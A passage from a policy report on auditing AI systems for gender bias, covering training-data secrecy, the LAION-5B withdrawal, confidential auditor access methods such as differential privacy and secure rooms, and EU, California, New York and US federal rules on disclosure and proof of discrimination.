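Training data also contain names, photographs and private details. Publishing a whole collection could expose people again, including women whose intimate images someone posted without their consent. But companies have been reluctant to tell even individuals about their personal data. Researchers at two Californian universities sent personal-data requests to AI companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. None of the replies addressed the researchers' question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

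The security argument for secrecy is strongest for model weights because a company can't recall them after a leak. Casper and colleagues also cite experiments in which a little retraining removed a model's safeguards. Publishing a filter's list of blocked words would help people who want to make fake nudes avoid those words. The risk that developers will train on known test questions justifies some secrecy too, but it also requires auditors to keep their questions from developers.

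### The withdrawal of LAION-5B

LAION-5B, the public dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, shows the risk a publisher can take by making data open. It contained links to almost six billion captioned images. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 3,000 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material among them, about 1,000 of which outside organisations had confirmed. Much of the work involved comparing digital fingerprints of the files with those of known abuse images, which didn't require anyone to look at the pictures.

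LAION took the collection offline, along with the smaller LAION-400M. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations. In the eight months between, researchers who wanted to repeat a study of Stable Diffusion's training data had no official copy. Anyone who had already downloaded the images risked possessing illegal ones.

A company that had privately collected the same web pages might have had the same files on its servers, but no outsider could have checked. LAION, a non-profit, had to withdraw its best-known dataset and clean it up in public because it had let outsiders inspect it. A company that keeps its data secret avoids having to do this, whether or not the data are clean.

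Regulators could reduce this disadvantage by making every developer run the same comparison and report how many matches it found. The EU asks only for a general description of how developers remove illegal content. OpenAI answers that its measures for GPT-6 Astra "may include" fingerprint matching, keyword rules and classifiers, without saying which of them it used.

### Access without publication

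Auditors could study confidential material without taking a copy. Casper and colleagues describe technical, physical and legal ways to arrange this.

With a structured interface, the auditor sends a program to the company's server, where it runs on the real model and returns only its results. An auditor could use this to neutralise a gender direction in a commercial hiring model, as Karvonen and Marks did with open-weight ones, and see whether its decisions changed. The company has to check what the results reveal. For example, if an interface shows that a weight multiplied by an activation of 3 gives 12, the auditor can work out that the weight is 4. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a procedure for companies to object to particular requests and have someone settle the dispute. They say designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface is an open research problem.

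Similar queries could cover private training data:

1. The company gives the auditor a small mock dataset in the same format as the real one.
2. The auditor writes a program, for instance to count women in pictures with captions like "a photo of an engineer", and corrects its mistakes on the mock data.
3. The company runs the program on the real data and returns only the totals.

To protect individuals, the company can add a small random number to each total, a technique called differential privacy:

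reported count = true count + random noise

In an invented example, 5,000 of 50,000 pictures of engineers show women, and the noise added to that count is typically about 14. The reported share would still be within a few hundredths of a percentage point of the true 10%. If someone asked whether one particular woman's photograph was in the data, the true count would be 0 or 1, and the noise would hide the answer. Each further query reveals a little more, so the company has to limit how many it answers.

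With this arrangement, an auditor could learn how common women are among the training examples that resemble users' prompts, the question that Seshadri and colleagues' study raised about closed models. The check needn't take long, since OpenAI's own count of captions for DALL·E 2 took minutes. But the auditor has to trust that the company ran the program on the complete data.

In a secure room, auditors work with the real material on the company's premises. Casper and colleagues compare this with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 experts. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to a similar arrangement in a copyright lawsuit, allowing lawyers for the authors suing it to inspect training data on a computer without internet access at its San Francisco office. An auditor of gender bias could use such a room to read post-training examples and see how the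 answers portray women, which a word count might miss.

Auditors would also have a legal duty of confidentiality, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be a bigger leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. The duty should cover the data but not the findings, so that auditors can publish their results and warn the people affected.

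| Arrangement | A gender question it could answer | Whether anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interface | Does a commercial model use gender when it screens applicants? | In part: OpenAI has let customers retrain GPT-3.5 without seeing its weights |
| Queries tested on mock data | Did a filter remove more women than men? | Casper and colleagues describe it as a proposal |
| Secure room | How do post-training examples portray women at work? | Yes, for training data in copyright suits |
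| Confidentiality duty | What did the company's own bias tests find, and what did it change? | Yes, in financial auditing |
| Legal protection for researchers | Does a public chatbot advise women differently? | In part, through court rulings |

Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit auditors' access unless the law requires them to grant it. A voluntary audit can improve a company's reputation, but the company chooses the auditor, the questions and often what the public learns.

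### Legal protection for researchers

An outside researcher can run a paired test without secret data, but may break a company's terms of service by sending thousands of automated queries or using invented identities. The company can then close the researcher's account or sue.

In 2020 a US federal court ruled that researchers would not commit a crime under the main federal hacking law if they broke hiring websites' terms by creating fake job-seeker profiles to test for discrimination. The ruling didn't stop companies from suing for breach of contract. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt research into bias in generative AI from the ban on bypassing digital locks. One reason was that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from account bans and terms of service.

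X Corp. sued non-profits in 2023 over research on hate speech. In autumn 2026, the appeals judges seemed sceptical of the company's case, and one doubted that the non-profits could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. But even if the non-profits win, they will have spent three years in court, and the risk of such a long case could deter a university researcher with no legal budget.

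Some researchers have proposed a "safe harbour", a promise by companies not to sue or ban people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules. This would protect tests of salary advice or hiring, but it wouldn't be enough for tests that might produce illegal images, because a company can't waive criminal law.

### The EU's public summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rule. Since August 2025, anyone who puts a new general-purpose model on the EU market has had to publish a summary of its training content, even if the model is open source. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary covers data from every stage of training, from pre-training to post-training, including synthetic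 data (data generated by AI models).

The Commission expects the summaries to help companies that build on a model to judge how diverse its data is and to avoid discrimination. But the template calls for demographic characteristics of the data as a whole only where the information is "readily available", relevant and practicable to give. A developer that has never counted the women in its data therefore has no figure to report, and the template gives it no reason to collect one. The template also doesn't require the exact mix of sources, and developers choose the size of each type of data from three very broad ranges.

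The act also requires most developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that describes, where applicable, how they looked for bias in their data. This documentation could be much more useful for studying gender, but developers don't have to publish it. They have to give it to the regulator on request.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their availability and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv, whose article doesn't mention discrimination (*L'UE demande aux développeurs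 d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

Enforcement prompted companies to publish. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, but the first version of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026, three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin had found 39 summaries by 7 August, according to AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). By early December its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the lab could find none.

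The lab has graded 64 of the summaries for transparency and usefulness. The best grades went mostly to smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative. All the graded summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic received a D+ for usefulness. The AI Office is investigating whether published summaries comply with the act.

### California's training data law

California's AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to generative AI systems released since 2022. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics that developers must cover, including who owns the datasets, how large they are, whether they contain personal information and whether the developer used synthetic data. The list does not include gender or any other demographic characteristic.

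The topic most relevant to an auditor is whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why. OpenAI could have answered that question for DALL·E 2 without mentioning that its filters had affected women more than men.

The law sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general unfair competition law, according to Popular AI. xAI argues that the law unconstitutionally compels speech, is too vague and takes its trade secrets. On 4 March a federal judge refused to suspend the law, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) also reports. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. The law remains in force.

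California argues that the summaries help people compare systems and identify possible sources of bias. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which supports the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that outsiders can hardly judge whether a system is fair without basic information about its data. But the summaries published so far contain too little to help. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's first summaries offered only broad descriptions.

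### What a published summary tells an auditor

OpenAI has published documents under both the EU and California laws. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), written for the EU, is seven pages long. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers all its systems in a few paragraphs.

| What an auditor of gender bias would ask | EU summary for GPT-6 Astra | California disclosure |
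|---|---|---|
| How often do women and men appear? | No figures | No figures |
| Which websites did the data come from? | Names Common Crawl; describes other sites only by type | "Publicly available data" |
| Did filtering remove more women than men? | States only that OpenAI filtered for quality, safety and other purposes | States only that OpenAI processes data to improve performance and accuracy |
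| Who wrote the human examples? | OpenAI, its vendors and "experienced professionals" | Users, human trainers and researchers |
| Which models wrote the synthetic data? | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus specialised models it doesn't name | States only that OpenAI used synthetic data |

The list of models is the most useful entry. An auditor who found a skew in GPT-6 Astra would know to try the same prompts on GPT-5.6. Finding the same skew there wouldn't prove that GPT-6 Astra had inherited it, because the models may also share other data.

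The EU template asks large developers to list the top 10% of the domain names they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. OpenAI instead describes types of site, such as research repositories, legal resources and "community and general-interest sites". With the names, an auditor could have sampled the sites and studied how they describe women. The sample wouldn't show what OpenAI's filters had kept, but it would be a better starting point than the categories OpenAI gave.

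### Access to platforms and audits of hiring tools

Two other laws require evidence of how systems affect people, which may be more useful for tracing gendered harm than a description of training data.

The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines. The research must concern risks to society in the EU, which under the act include gender-based violence. Researchers have been able to apply since 29 October 2025. They must be independent of commercial interests and show that they can protect the data. A national regulator decides on each request, and the platform can ask for changes if access would endanger security or trade secrets.

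A researcher could use this procedure to ask X how many requests to undress people its Grok account received and how many it refused. Both numbers are missing from the outside counts. The procedure wouldn't cover a chatbot that is neither part of such a platform nor large enough to qualify as a search engine. The act also gives researchers access to public data, and part of the €120 million fine on X was for failing to provide it. As Cen and Alur note, the act separately requires these platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaches.

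New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that makes hiring or promotion decisions or substantially assists with them. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and must publish a summary of the results. For tools that select candidates, the auditor calculates:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group / selection rate for the most selected group

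If a tool selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the ratio for women is 15/20, or 0.75. The auditor calculates the same ratio for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex, which can reveal a problem that affects only Black women, for example.

Of these laws, only this one makes companies publish a figure comparing women with men. The auditor needs records of decisions, but not the model's weights or training data. The published figure is a ratio, which doesn't explain why a gap exists, and an even ratio can hide unfairness if the women who applied were better qualified. It covers selection but not pay, where Gerszberg and colleagues found a bias in the opposite direction. The law sets no minimum ratio, and the maximum fine is $1,500 per violation.

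Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller reported that the city had checked 32 companies and found one apparent violation. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17.

The AI Act will go further for hiring systems, which it classes as high-risk, by requiring their developers to examine training data for bias. In 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. According to Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), amendments in 2026 pushed back some of the act's deadlines and added protections against non-consensual intimate deepfakes.

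### US federal policy and government testing

US federal policy since 2025 has moved away from bias testing. In January 2025 President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. In April 2025 he ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules, under which a practice can be unlawful because it disadvantages one group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. According to the order, such rules push employers to consider race and sex to avoid lawsuits.

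A July 2025 order requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be accurate and ideologically neutral. It criticises an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, and it treats the "manipulation" of racial or sexual representation in outputs as a form of bias. Changing historical figures in this way is a real fault, which prompt rewriting can cause. But the order doesn't require anyone to measure whether a model gives women and men equal advice or recommends equal pay for them.

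The federal government has also opposed state laws. In 2026 the Justice Department intervened in a suit by xAI against a Colorado law that would require impact assessments for AI used in decisions such as hiring and lending. In August the department also supported xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on nudify tools (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

Government testing of the most advanced models seems to leave out gender bias. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. When the British government renamed its own institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said explicitly that the institute would not focus on bias. Under the EU's code of practice for the most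 powerful models, developers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but the code does not prescribe any test of how a model treats women and men.

These institutes have access that outside auditors lack, including to some models before release. They could add a paired test of salary advice with little extra work.

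### Who has to prove discrimination

If neither legal requirements nor government testing produces the evidence, a woman who thinks an AI system has discriminated against her usually has to find it herself. In a US disparate-impact case, she must normally identify the particular employment practice that caused the disadvantage. If she can show that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, she may challenge the process as a whole, which could help when a decision combines a recruiter's judgment with an AI tool's output. The employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and necessary only after she has shown the disadvantage.

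A claimant with few records may be unable to get that far. In an invented example, she learns what happened to 20 applicants. Three of the ten women got an interview, compared with five of the ten men. If the process treated everyone alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 65% of the time. The employer has records of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, with the same interview rates of 30% and 50%. Chance would almost never produce such a gap in a group that size. She would therefore find it almost impossible to prove unequal treatment that the employer could easily prove but does not want to.

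She needs enough evidence to bring a plausible case before she can ask a court to order the employer to hand over its records. Federal agencies can also demand records, but since the April 2025 order they are less likely to pursue a disparate-impact case for her.

Cen and Alur point out that an audit's starting presumption determines who needs evidence. If the law presumes that a system is fair, missing data protect the company. If it presumed the opposite, the employer in the example would have to show that any gap between women and men was small. The 20 known cases couldn't show that either, so the employer would have to open its records. However, some fair systems would fail under this approach, especially those of small employers with few applicants.

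Under EU equality law, if a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. In Danfoss, a Danish case from 1989, the EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to opaque pay systems. If nobody could tell how an employer set pay, and women in a fairly large group earned less on average than men, the employer had to prove that its system didn't discriminate. An opaque AI tool that recommends salaries looks like a close modern parallel, but the claimant would still need figures showing that women earned less on average. The court decided in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, although judges may hold a complete refusal to disclose information against the employer.

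In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability, which it withdrew in 2025. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts could also have presumed that a fault had caused the harm. A revised directive on defective products, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, contains similar rules and covers software. It compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property or data. A woman made ill by a fake nude might be able to use it if she could identify the tool, but she could not use it to claim for losing a job or part of her salary.
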